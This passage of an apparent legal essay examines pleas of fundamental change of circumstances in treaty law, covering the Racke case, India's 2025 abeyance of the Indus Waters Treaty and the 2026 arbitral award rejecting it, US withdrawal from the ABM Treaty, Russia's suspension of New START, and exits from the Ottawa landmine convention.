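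By that standard, the Community's conduct was borderline. Yugoslavia had about five weeks' warning, much more than the six days' notice Hungary gave. But the warnings were threats meant to enforce a ceasefire, and the judgment does not indicate that the Community consulted Yugoslavia about the agreement itself.

### How far the case is a precedent

The Court of Justice was created by treaty, but in this case it acted like a national court reviewing its own government. The Council and the Commission defended the regulation, and their only opponent was a company that wanted to pay less duty. Nobody represented Yugoslavia, whereas Slovakia had contested Hungary's case in The Hague.

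The ruling was also narrow, because the Court held only that the Council had made no manifest error. A tribunal with full powers of review could still find an ordinary error. *A. Racke GmbH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz* (Kokott and Hoffmeister, 1999), a note on the case in an American law journal, summarizes the ruling more broadly, as holding that the Council had not acted contrary to customary international law. According to Castillo de la Torre, a decision for Racke would have restored the concessions only within Community law and only as far as Racke needed them, without deciding whether the agreement was suspended between the Community and Yugoslavia. He acknowledges that it would still have weakened the Community's position in the conflict, which gave the judges a reason for caution.

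He also cites research by Eyal Benvenisti to support the view that national judges who rule on whether a treaty is still valid are usually justifying a position their government has already taken. The Court of Justice did not simply approve whatever the Community did, and had previously annulled decisions by which it had concluded international agreements. But those rulings concerned who had the power to act and other internal matters, and the Court had generally not questioned the foreign-policy judgement.

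The war limits the precedent further. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves open how hostilities between states affect treaties, and in 2011 the International Law Commission adopted separate draft articles on armed conflict. As Zrilič explains, these are not binding, but they also cover the effect of a civil war on a state's treaties with outsiders. Their starting point is that armed conflict does not in itself end or suspend a treaty. A government in the Council's position today could argue from the draft articles as well as from Article 62, but the draft articles would not be available to a government responding to a technological change in peacetime.

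### The claim that the plea has never succeeded

Some courts have upheld pleas of changed circumstances, though lawyers often say that none ever has. Zrilič writes that courts have generally been wary of the doctrine and calls *Racke* a notable exception. Castillo de la Torre mentions another from Portugal, where a 1983 decree-law conflicted with the rules implementing a Geneva convention on bills of exchange. Portuguese courts, including the Constitutional Court in 1985, held that changed circumstances had ended the international obligation. In Austria, the Constitutional Court refused a request to make the government denounce a bilateral agreement under Article 62. In all these cases, the judges left in place what their own authorities had chosen to do, whether that was to drop a treaty or to keep it.

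The claim is accurate if limited to disputes between states. France, Iceland and Hungary all relied on changed circumstances before an international court and lost, and no state is known to have won on this ground against another state that contested it. *Racke* does not change that record, because Yugoslavia was not before the court to contest the plea.

But the record probably makes the plea look weaker than it is, because the easiest cases seldom reach a court. Poland, for example, ended its old cultural agreements in 2001 without a lawsuit. When civil strife broke out in Suriname in 1982, the Netherlands suspended its bilateral treaties with it, which Zrilič lists among the examples of states invoking changed circumstances. Disputes come before international judges only when the other side still wants the treaty and has a legal route to defend it.

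## India and the Indus Waters Treaty, 2025 to 2026: the newest ruling

India declared in April 2025 that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The treaty allowed Pakistan to contest this before an arbitral tribunal, whereas Yugoslavia had no court in which to contest the European Community's suspension. On 31 August 2026, the tribunal unanimously held that the treaty was still fully in force. India had cited advances in dam technology among several changes since 1960, so the ruling is the most recent test of whether a new technology can release a state from a treaty.

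### The 1960 bargain

India and Pakistan signed the treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960, after nine years of negotiations brokered by the World Bank. It gives India full use of the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and assigns Pakistan the three western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). Pakistan's share is roughly 80 per cent of the basin's water, according to King's Global Affairs' *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (2026).

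The western rivers cross territory that India controls before they reach Pakistan. India may use them only for limited purposes, including run-of-river hydroelectric plants, which depend on the river's natural flow and store very little water. An annex to the treaty sets detailed limits on how India designs and operates these plants. *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes Pakistan's view that, under the treaty, India was not meant to be able "to control and manipulate flows of water" from these rivers.

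The treaty has no withdrawal clause. The two governments can modify it, but under Article XII(4) it continues "until terminated by a duly ratified treaty concluded for that purpose". Questions go first to a Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. If the commissioners cannot agree, certain technical questions can go to a neutral expert, who is an engineer, and any question can go to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers.

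### From renegotiation to "abeyance"

India first tried to change the treaty by agreement. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*, an Indian legal commentary from October 2025, says India had been asking Pakistan for about two years to discuss modifying it in light of changed circumstances.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. The next day India's foreign secretary announced that India would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border ...". A formal letter followed on 24 April, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces it in full.

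In the letter, India referred to the "fundamental changes in the circumstances" cited in its earlier requests. It named two, a significantly altered population and the need to develop clean energy faster, and mentioned "other changes in the assumptions underlying the sharing of waters". It also accused Pakistan of breaching the treaty by refusing to negotiate, and of sustained terrorism that had made it harder for India to use its rights under the treaty. India's decision took effect immediately.

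The announcement and the letter are hard to reconcile. If India could no longer accept the treaty because its population had grown and it needed more electricity, a Pakistani promise about terrorism would not have solved the problem. The condition in the announcement reads more like a countermeasure, meant to make Pakistan change its conduct. In the letter, India also said that the changes required a "re-assessment of obligations", which is a request to renegotiate. Article 62 gives a state no right to better terms, though the threat of leaving may persuade the other side to negotiate.

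Pakistan replied on 8 May that "abeyance" was not a term of international law, that the treaty remained in full force, and that India could take any complaint to the treaty's dispute procedures. It denied that it had ever refused to discuss India's concerns. The two countries were exchanging military strikes that week and agreed on a ceasefire on 10 May. Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, also said publicly that the treaty was not suspended.

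Naho Mirumachi of King's College London, cited by King's Global Affairs, considers the word "abeyance" ambiguous by design. The ambiguity helped India avoid saying which rule of treaty law it was using, and none of its statements mentioned the Vienna Convention. But India could hardly follow the procedure for suspending a treaty without saying that it was suspending one. On the duty to consult before leaving, India could point to two years of requests to talk, far more than Hungary's six days, but those requests had proposed changing the treaty rather than halting it.

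### A tribunal that India does not recognize

The tribunal that ruled in 2026 already existed when India made its announcement. Pakistan had started the arbitration on 19 August 2016 because it believed two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, broke the treaty's design limits. India then asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert to decide essentially the same questions. The Bank let both procedures go ahead, and in October 2022 it appointed Michel Lino as the expert.

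India objected that December that the court of arbitration lacked competence, and it has stayed away from the court's proceedings. It did take part in the proceedings before Lino, filing arguments in 2024. Its foreign ministry says that the World Bank set up the court in breach of the treaty and that everything the court does is therefore void. The complaint is not frivolous, because two bodies deciding nearly identical questions might contradict each other, and India had a plausible reason to prefer that an engineer decide engineering questions.

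In July 2023 the tribunal held that it was properly constituted and that the appointment of a neutral expert did not limit its powers. The treaty provides that a court of arbitration "shall decide all questions relating to its competence", and India accepted that provision when it ratified the treaty. India might reply that an unlawful body cannot make itself lawful by saying so, but if each government could decide for itself whether a tribunal was valid, either could stop any arbitration by objecting.

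On 27 June 2025 the tribunal held that India could not remove its jurisdiction by placing the treaty that created the tribunal in abeyance. Under customary law a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on the situation on the day the case begins, so nothing India did alone in 2025 could affect a case from 2016. The tribunal also relied on the 1972 decision about the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, in a case that India had brought against Pakistan. To reach this ruling, the tribunal did not need to decide what "abeyance" meant or whether a change of circumstances could justify it.

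India's position was weaker than Iceland's because India acted almost nine years after Pakistan started the arbitration, whereas Iceland had announced the end of its agreement before Britain went to court. A government that plans to plead changed circumstances would do better to act before anyone sues it, though acting early did not help Iceland.

The arbitration continued without India. An award in August 2025 interpreted the treaty's rules on the western rivers and on new run-of-river plants, and another in May 2026 addressed how much water such plants may hold for their operation (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026). In March 2026 Pakistan asked for temporary restrictions on construction at Ratle. The tribunal heard that request and the question of the treaty's status together, in a three-day hearing that ended on 28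 April (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026).

Hearing only one side is risky, particularly on a doctrine that depends on facts from 65 years earlier. The tribunal assembled India's case from its letters and its officials' public statements, much as the International Court had done for Iceland. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, for the August 2025 award the tribunal had also questioned Pakistan at length, ordered it to produce historical evidence and consulted material that Pakistan had not supplied. Even so, a letter of five short paragraphs cannot adequately replace a legal argument, and India never presented the most important evidence, which would have shown what its negotiators had assumed in 1960.

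A five-member tribunal issued the rulings. Professor Sean Murphy chairs it, and the other members come from Belgium, the United States, Jordan and Australia. Press reports often attribute the rulings to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but that organization, based in The Hague, acted as the tribunal's secretariat.

The arbitrators had to apply the treaty first and then, where necessary, conventions that both states expressly recognize and customary international law. The treaty was signed almost twenty years before the Vienna Convention came into force, so the Convention did not apply directly, and the customary rule on fundamental change of circumstances governed India's plea.

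### Five changes and three reasons for rejecting them

The fullest account of the Award of 31 August 2026 is ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). The tribunal started with the text of the treaty, which the parties can end only by mutual consent. It then asked whether general international law nevertheless gave India another way to leave. The mutual-consent clause therefore did not prevent the tribunal from considering a plea of changed circumstances. The plea failed, so the tribunal did not need to say what would have happened if it had succeeded.

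India had cited five changes: population, energy needs, advances in dam technology, cross-border terrorism and climate change. The tribunal held that none of them met the conditions. According to ThePrint, each was foreseeable when the parties signed, was not central to their consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations. ThePrint does not say which reasons applied to which change, but a plea fails if any one condition is unmet, and each of the five changes has an obvious weakness.

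Population growth is the easiest argument to reject. Negotiators in 1960 could expect both countries' populations to keep growing, and a larger population increases India's need for water without changing what it must leave in the western rivers. Pakistan's population has grown too, which makes the treaty more valuable to Pakistan.

Today's demand for clean energy was probably harder to foresee, since few governments in 1960 thought about limiting carbon emissions. But India's need for electricity was foreseeable, and the treaty deals with it by permitting hydroelectric plants. India would like to build more or bigger plants than the design limits allow.

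Climate change is a better argument than either of these, because it may alter the rivers themselves. If India had promised to deliver a fixed volume of water every year, and shrinking glaciers later made this possible only if Indian farmers gave up irrigation, a tribunal might well accept that the duty was no longer the one India had undertaken. But the treaty allocates whole rivers, so if a western river carries less water, Pakistan receives less and India's duty to leave it alone stays much the same. Treaties that set fixed quantities are more open to this argument than treaties that divide whatever is available.

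India had a more interesting argument about terrorism than its letter suggests. It could have argued that peaceful relations were an essential basis of the treaty, as the European judges had found for the Community's agreement with Yugoslavia. Two pieces of evidence would have supported this. India's ambassador to the United Nations pointed out that the preamble speaks of goodwill and friendship. And according to King's Global Affairs, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, said at the signing that the treaty's material benefits mattered less than its psychological and emotional ones.

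Relations were already bad when the parties signed, which weakens this argument. They provided for compulsory arbitration, which suggests that they expected serious disputes, and then applied the treaty through several armed conflicts. The two governments may have hoped the treaty would produce goodwill, but they do not seem to have made goodwill a condition. Terrorism also does not change what the treaty requires India to do with the water.

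### Why better dams did not release India

The April letter did not explicitly mention dam technology, though India may have meant to include it among the "other changes". But Bisaria, an Indian diplomat, told the German broadcaster DW that treaty law allows a state to revise or end a treaty because of significant changes, such as advances in dam-building and climate change.

India could have developed the argument from the dispute over the Ratle plant. Pakistan objects to the plant's spillway, power intake, freeboard (the height of the dam above the water), and operating pool size. The treaty's 1960 rules still constrain how engineers design these features. India could have said that the rules reflected what engineers could build then, and that a modern plant could produce more power without depriving Pakistan of water.

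Whether the parties foresaw advances in dam design depends on how broadly one describes those advances. They can hardly have predicted the specific designs engineers developed decades later. But they wrote rules for plants that did not yet exist, in a treaty with no end date, so they must have expected engineers to keep improving dams. India's argument fails on foreseeability if the advances are described as broadly as the International Court of Justice described environmental knowledge in the Danube case.

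ThePrint's summary uses the word "foreseeable", which is a harder test for the state that wants to leave than Article 62's "not foreseen". Pakistan had argued that India's changes were both foreseeable and foreseen. If the tribunal did treat foreseeability as enough to defeat the plea, it moved the law closer to Fitzmaurice's stricter 1957 proposal, and this would most weaken pleas based on technology. This point carries limited weight because it rests on one word in a newspaper, and the plea would have failed even if the changes had been unforeseeable.

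India would have had even more difficulty with the essential basis of consent, because it would have had to show that both states agreed to the design limits because dams were then of a certain standard. Pakistan says the limits exist to keep India from controlling the flow. On that view, better engineering makes them more necessary, since a gate that can release or hold back more water is a greater danger to farmers downstream. A technical change that makes a restraint more burdensome for the state that accepted it can also make it more valuable to the state it protects. The same would be true of an agreement to limit AI, since the systems most worth building would also be the ones the other side most wanted to prevent.

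India's duties under the treaty also remained the same. It still had to keep its plants within the limits, and better engineering did not make that harder, though it did increase the benefit India was giving up. Iceland's argument about trawlers failed in 1973 because its duty to go to court had not changed. But Iceland was at least complaining that other countries' technology threatened its livelihood, whereas India was complaining that it could not make full use of technology available to it. India is therefore the closer parallel to a state that achieves an AI breakthrough and then finds an old limit inconvenient.

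A technical advance might transform an obligation if a treaty prescribed the method. If the parties had required India to use one type of gate, and engineers later discovered that it was liable to collapse, India would have to build something dangerous to comply, which would be much closer to a radical transformation. India does not appear to have claimed this, and the tribunal noted elsewhere in the Award that India has built, and is still building, many plants on the western rivers.

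Pakistan had made two further arguments against the whole plea in 2025. The first was that the treaty is akin to a boundary treaty and so exempt from the rule. This is doubtful, because the Vienna conference refused to extend the exemption to every treaty on territorial status. Pakistan also argued that India had waited too long, since it had applied the treaty for decades while its population rose and dams improved. This argument is more serious, but it is weaker against India's claim about climate change, which governments came to understand only gradually.

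Supporters of India's position tend to want a new treaty. Bisaria hoped for a "renegotiated successor" as part of a larger settlement on terrorism. Pratap (2026), in a journal article on the arbitration, wants the treaty updated for new technology and climate change, and thinks this depends on cooperation between the two countries. That is a sensible case for revision, but it does not mean that India may stop performing the treaty if Pakistan declines to revise it. Pratap acknowledges that the treaty already allows for modification, though this would be politically difficult.

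### Sovereignty, breach, conflict and countermeasures

India described its decision as a sovereign one. The tribunal answered that no rule lets a state end or suspend a treaty because it is sovereign. A state uses its sovereignty when it agrees to be bound, so India's argument would release every state from every treaty.

The tribunal then examined three possible material breaches by Pakistan. The first was its alleged refusal to negotiate, but the treaty does not oblige either party to negotiate amendments, and the correspondence showed that Pakistan had been willing to discuss adjustments. The second was that Pakistan challenged every project India proposed. The tribunal replied that the treaty expressly provides for such objections and that India had not alleged any abuse of the procedure. The tribunal called the third allegation, terrorism, serious but held that, even if true, it would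 not be a material breach of a treaty that regulates only the use of water.

The finding on negotiation shows a gap in the treaty, which permits the parties to amend it but, unlike the Danube treaty, does not oblige them to adapt it together. A state that wants new terms therefore has no obligation it can enforce against the other. This is close to the deadlock that persuaded the International Law Commission to keep the rule on changed circumstances, although, as the tribunal read the letters, Pakistan had not refused to talk.

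The fighting of May 2025 did not help India either, because the tribunal found that no international armed conflict existed at the time of the Award and that a treaty of this type would continue to operate during one. Pakistan had cited the International Law Commission's work on armed conflict, which lists treaties on international watercourses among those that presumably continue to operate during a war.

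Countermeasures were the legal ground that best fit what India had announced, but the tribunal rejected that plea too, holding that the conditions were not met. It added that the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent India from resuming performance of the treaty, and disable the procedures for settling disputes. A countermeasure should be pressure that a state can withdraw once the other side complies. Pakistan had also argued that abandoning the whole treaty was out of proportion to any wrong, and that India had not first raised its complaint through the proper channels.

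### After the Award

India rejected the Award the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the tribunal had "no jurisdiction whatsoever to pronounce on India's sovereign decisions", as DW reported, and that the treaty would remain in abeyance. Under Annexure G of the treaty, an award "shall be final and binding upon the Parties". The treaty does not make this conditional on both parties agreeing to how the tribunal was formed, contrary to ThePrint's report. Pakistan welcomed the ruling and hoped that it would bring the two countries back to working under the treaty (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*).

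Willem van Deursen, a hydrologist who had worked on water management in Pakistan, wrote in *A Ruling Without Consequence* (The Friday Times, 22 September 2026) that India was still withholding river data and blocking inspections. *The river in between* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that India's terms on the Indus had not changed.

Much of the breakdown began before the abeyance. According to van Deursen, India had withheld the flow data since 2023, and the Permanent Indus Commission had not met since May 2022. Full compliance with the Award would therefore require more than a return to the practice of early 2025. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) similarly describes the treaty as legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional.

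Pakistan has no obvious way to enforce the Award. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a state can ask the Security Council to act when its opponent ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but that article does not cover arbitral awards. Pakistan is also downstream, so it cannot retaliate by holding back water.

Non-compliance is dangerous because Pakistan is downstream of India. Pakistan told the tribunal in 2025 that India could cut off irrigation water while filling reservoirs, cause floods by suddenly releasing stored water, or flush out sediment that would damage land and infrastructure. It submitted measurements showing two large swings in the Chenab's flow in the weeks after the abeyance began, and attributed them to India emptying and refilling the reservoir of its Baglihar plant. India gave Pakistan no explanation, and the June 2025 ruling did not decide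 whether the accusation was correct.

Under the Award, India breaches the treaty each time it ignores the design limits or withholds data, and Pakistan can claim compensation or take countermeasures. If the abeyance had been lawful, India would have owed Pakistan nothing for these acts. Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* noted before the Award that a state's political rejection of a tribunal does not end the tribunal's legal existence. The ruling also gives the World Bank, lenders and other governments an authoritative answer if they have to decide whether the treaty still applies. However, the Award does not oblige India's engineers to stop work, and a government that considers the tribunal illegitimate will discount most of these legal effects.

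Along with the Award, the tribunal issued an order meant to address the most urgent practical problem. India may not pour concrete above specified levels on Ratle's dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert decides whether the design complies with the treaty. India must also report any change in its construction schedule, which it had stopped sharing. The tribunal refused two other measures Pakistan had requested because it found them unnecessary.

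The expert's decision is due in July 2027, and India was scheduled to finish most of the concrete before then. The tribunal acted early because reinforced concrete is extremely difficult and costly to remove. If India keeps building, any later ruling against the design will come after the dam is finished. The judges in the Danube case faced that situation in 1997 and told the parties to negotiate a solution that took the existing works into account.

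## Leaving arms treaties: missile defence in 2002, New START in 2023 and landmines in 2025

India had to rely on general treaty law because the Indus Waters Treaty has no withdrawal clause. Most arms control treaties have one, so a government can usually leave without proving a fundamental change of circumstances. It needs Article 62 only if it cannot use the clause, or if the clause is too slow or does not offer what it wants. The United States used the withdrawal clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to leave in 2002. Russia wanted to suspend New START immediately in 2023, and Ukraine wanted to do the same with the landmine treaty in 2025. The treaties' withdrawal clauses did not allow this, and both governments pleaded changed circumstances.

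### The United States and missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. This left both exposed to retaliation, which was meant to deter either from striking first. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing party had to describe those events in its notice.

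According to *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, the word "decides" in Article XV appears to let each party judge for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal exist, and the treaty has no mechanism for reviewing that decision.

The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said that the treaty hindered his government's ability to develop defences against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. In the formal note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared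 to use them against it, and that more states were developing long-range missiles. It also mentioned that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and that relations with Russia had become cooperative.

Bush said the parties had signed the ABM Treaty "in a vastly different world", which sounds like a plea of changed circumstances. The one good argument under Article 62 would have been that the treaty rested on hostility between two superpowers, and by 2001 one of them and most of the hostility were gone. But it was late to argue that the Soviet collapse had undermined the treaty, because the United States had kept applying it for a decade afterwards. Kellerhals, a reporter for the government's Washington File, noted that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had signed memoranda in 1997 tying them to its terms, which is why they too received notices. The United States also had the same obligation as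 in 1972, not to build a national missile defence, and only its wish to build one had grown.

Under Article XV, the United States did not have to show that the spread of missiles was unforeseen or that its obligations had changed. No tribunal had the power to review its reasons for withdrawing. One that did might have doubted whether thirty years of gradual proliferation counted as an "event", or whether the attacks of September 2001, carried out with hijacked airliners, were related to missile defence.

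Russia did not dispute the legal basis. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, acknowledged that the treaty gave each party the right to leave in extraordinary circumstances. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The United States had left a central arms control treaty to build a technology the treaty prohibited, and legally it only had to explain its decision in writing and wait six months.

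### Russia and New START

New START, signed in 2010, capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and let each side check the other through inspections, data exchanges and notifications. It had a supreme-interests clause like the one in the 1972 treaty, but required three months' notice. In February 2021 the parties used the treaty's one-time option to extend it for five years.

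On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out that the treaty does not provide for suspension. The Russian parliament approved the suspension the next day, and under the law Putin signed on 28 February, only the president can decide whether Russia resumes participation.

A Russian Foreign Ministry statement issued on the day of the announcement gave two recognizable legal grounds without citing the Vienna Convention. It said American hostility had created a radically new security environment, which "de facto amounts to a fundamental change of circumstances" since the signing. It also accused the United States of a material breach. According to the ministry, Washington had removed more than 100 launchers and other strategic weapons from the treaty's count, either by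 renaming them or by declaring them converted without letting Russia properly verify the conversions.

The ministry based the first ground on the treaty's preamble, in which the parties referred to indivisible security, mutual trust and cooperation. It said that Russia would not have signed without these principles. The Court of Justice of the European Communities used a preamble similarly in 1998, to infer that a trade agreement with Yugoslavia depended on peace. But a trade agreement depends on friendly relations much more than an agreement to limit nuclear weapons does. States negotiate such limits, and insist on inspections, because they do not fully trust each other, so the limits become more useful as hostility grows.

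Russia's complaint about American missile defences has a different weakness. According to the ministry, Russia declared when it joined New START that the treaty would be viable only if the United States did not expand those defences. The declaration is good evidence that the issue was essential to Russia, but equally good evidence that Russia foresaw the expansion. It also does not show that the United States shared Russia's assumption.

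Russia had a better argument about inspections. The ministry said that Ukraine had used American technical and intelligence help to attack Russian bases covered by the treaty, and that Washington was now demanding access to those bases. Admitting an inspector from a country that is helping to attack the site is arguably a different obligation from admitting one in peacetime. This is the only part of the statement that describes a change in what Russia had to do, rather than in its willingness to do it.

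Even that argument is probably barred, because a state cannot plead a change that results from its own breach. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 in violation of the United Nations Charter, whose obligations it owes to every other member, including the United States. The attacks on Russia's bases and much of the Western hostility it complained about followed from that invasion. Russia also claimed material breach, and its ministry said that the United States had been violating the limits for a long time. But Russia had agreed to extend the treaty only two years earlier, and may have lost the right to rely on older breaches by doing so.

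Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from New START on three months' notice, but it suspended the treaty instead. Withdrawal would have ended the treaty, and restoring it would have required a new negotiation. Suspension took effect at once and let Russia return when it chose, as Roosevelt's suspension of the Load Line Convention had done for the United States in 1941. The foreign ministry called the decision reversible and set out what Washington would have to do, including making an effort at "general de-escalation". As with India's abeyance of the Indus Waters Treaty, that condition resembles a countermeasure more than a claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

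The ministry also promised that Russia would keep to the numerical limits for the life of the treaty and continue to notify the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia stopped the data exchanges and other notifications. Inspections had already ended because Russia had refused to accept one in August 2022.

The United States rejected Russia's legal argument but stayed in the treaty. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. As countermeasures, the United States withheld its data update in March and, from 1 June, also withheld notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit in test flights. It warned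 Russia beforehand, offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied, and continued to observe the treaty's numerical limits.

The two governments therefore behaved in much the same way despite disagreeing completely about the law. Both said they were keeping to the limits, and neither let the other check. The United States held that the treaty still bound Russia to the limits, while Russia held that it was observing them by choice. No court had jurisdiction to decide which was right.

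New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) described the 2023 suspension as a response to a "fundamental change in the security situation", a looser phrase than the government had used at the time. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Moscow considered both parties free of all obligations under the treaty, including its core limits. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty expired but had received no formal reply from Washington. Its existing voluntary promise to observe them lasted only as long as the treaty.

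### Five lawful exits from the landmine ban

Under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, states promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. A party may withdraw under Article 20 if it gives six months' notice and fully explains its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

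Five neighbours of Russia used this clause in 2025. The *Final report* (2025) of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's annual meeting lists notices from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five argued that the war in Ukraine had changed their security situation. None had to prove that the change met the conditions of Article 62, and none was at war when its six-month notice period ended. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026 and left 162 parties, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

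The other parties did not contest the withdrawals. At the Geneva meeting they recorded their regret that five states had left, "exercising their national sovereignty pursuant to Article 20". Leaving the convention probably released the five from any ban on these mines. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* casts doubt on whether anyone could hold Finland or Lithuania to a customary ban. Important military powers, including the United States, China and Russia, never joined the convention. The five did promise to respect the general laws of war.

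### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine gave almost the same reason as its neighbours but could not use the same clause, because a withdrawal during the war would have had no effect until the fighting ended, when Ukraine would have needed mines much less. In June 2025 its foreign ministry still spoke of withdrawing. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports the ministry as saying that Russia had gained an asymmetric advantage from its mass use of mines, and that such circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined.

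In July parliament voted instead to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression completely stops, with 299 deputies in favour, according to Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. The one-sentence notice in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) refers to the Vienna Convention without naming an article, but the law itself was "guided by the provisions of Article 62", as quoted in a text on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service.

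According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Ukraine said in the draft law that it had not foreseen a war with Russia because it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it. Ukraine argued that the invasion had therefore removed an essential basis of its consent to the mine ban.

Ukraine had a stronger case than Russia in one respect, because it had not caused the change it complained of. But the essential basis for consent has to be one that the parties shared, and it is hard to believe that more than 150 other states accepted a worldwide ban on the assumption that Russia would honour a promise to Ukraine. Ukraine also knew when it became a party in 2006 that Russia was outside the convention and free to use mines, so that legal imbalance was not a later change.

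Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, in effect answers this in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Like Árnadóttir, he reads Article 62 as excluding only changes that the parties actually foresaw. That reading fits the wording but does not help Ukraine much. The parties wrote a rule for members that want to leave while at war, so they must have foreseen that members would go to war. Ukraine would have to argue that they did not foresee a war of this size or against this enemy.

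Kolb also suggests that Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against a state willing to use mines. This argument resembles the theory of a tacit condition, which the International Law Commission rejected as a fiction. Kolb considers the plea "quite uncertain", partly because the convention bans the use of mines in all circumstances.

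The last test is whether the change radically transformed the obligations. In Iceland's case the danger came from other countries' trawlers, and the duty to go to court did not add to it. Ukraine's danger came partly from performing the treaty, because Russian infantry could more easily cross each stretch of front that Ukraine left unmined. If greater harm from keeping a promise can ever transform the promise, it should do so here. But the parties had promised not to use mines in war as well as in peace, and soldiers normally want mines only in war. Ukraine had therefore accepted the burden of fighting without them, even if that burden turned out to be far heavier than its government had expected. A treaty that did not mention war would leave more room for the argument.

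The foreign ministry had also said that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence under the United Nations Charter. That right allows a state to fight back, but it does not release the state from weapons limits it accepted for wartime. If it did, those limits would bind only aggressors.

Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes Article 62 when hostilities break out between states, which slightly overstates the effect of Article 73. The article leaves open how hostilities affect treaties, so Ukraine could still appeal to the customary rule on changed circumstances. But Ukraine would then also face the presumption that treaties survive armed conflict, and a ban on a weapon of war seems among the least likely treaties to be an exception.

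Ukraine's earlier conduct also counts against it. The war began in 2014, but Ukraine kept reducing its reported stock of mines, from about 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. It told the depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's records, that it could not guarantee the convention's application in occupied territory, and in 2016 and 2018 it asked for a solution to the problems the aggression had created. Those messages help Ukraine somewhat, since it had not stayed silent. It could also argue that the full-scale invasion of 2022 was a new change of circumstances, but it waited more than three years after the invasion to invoke it.

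Kolb finds no better ground for Ukraine's suspension, since Russia could not have breached a convention it never joined, nothing made performance impossible, and the other parties had not consented. He accepts that a right to withdraw normally includes the lesser right to suspend. But a state suspending on this basis must meet the conditions for withdrawal, so Ukraine's suspension would begin only when the war ended. On the same reasoning, Russia might have lawfully suspended New START by invoking the treaty's supreme-interests clause and waiting three months.

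### Objections and results

Ukraine declared the suspension effective from 17 July 2025 and notified the United Nations Secretary-General, the convention's depositary, the next day. It did not wait the three months that Article 65 normally requires. A country under invasion has as strong a claim as any to the exception for "special urgency", but other parties can still object. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland did so on 17 October, Norway on 20 October and Colombia in December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine. The Swiss government condemned Russia's war and its use of mines, but said that Ukraine's announcement had "no legal effect".

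In December 2025 the parties meeting in Geneva affirmed that the convention does not allow a party to suspend it. They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further with them, and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. Ukraine is not on the list of participating states. The parties did not answer the Article 62 argument, which concerns general treaty law rather than what the convention itself permits. Still, their clear statement makes it very hard to argue that they understood the ban as depending on peace.

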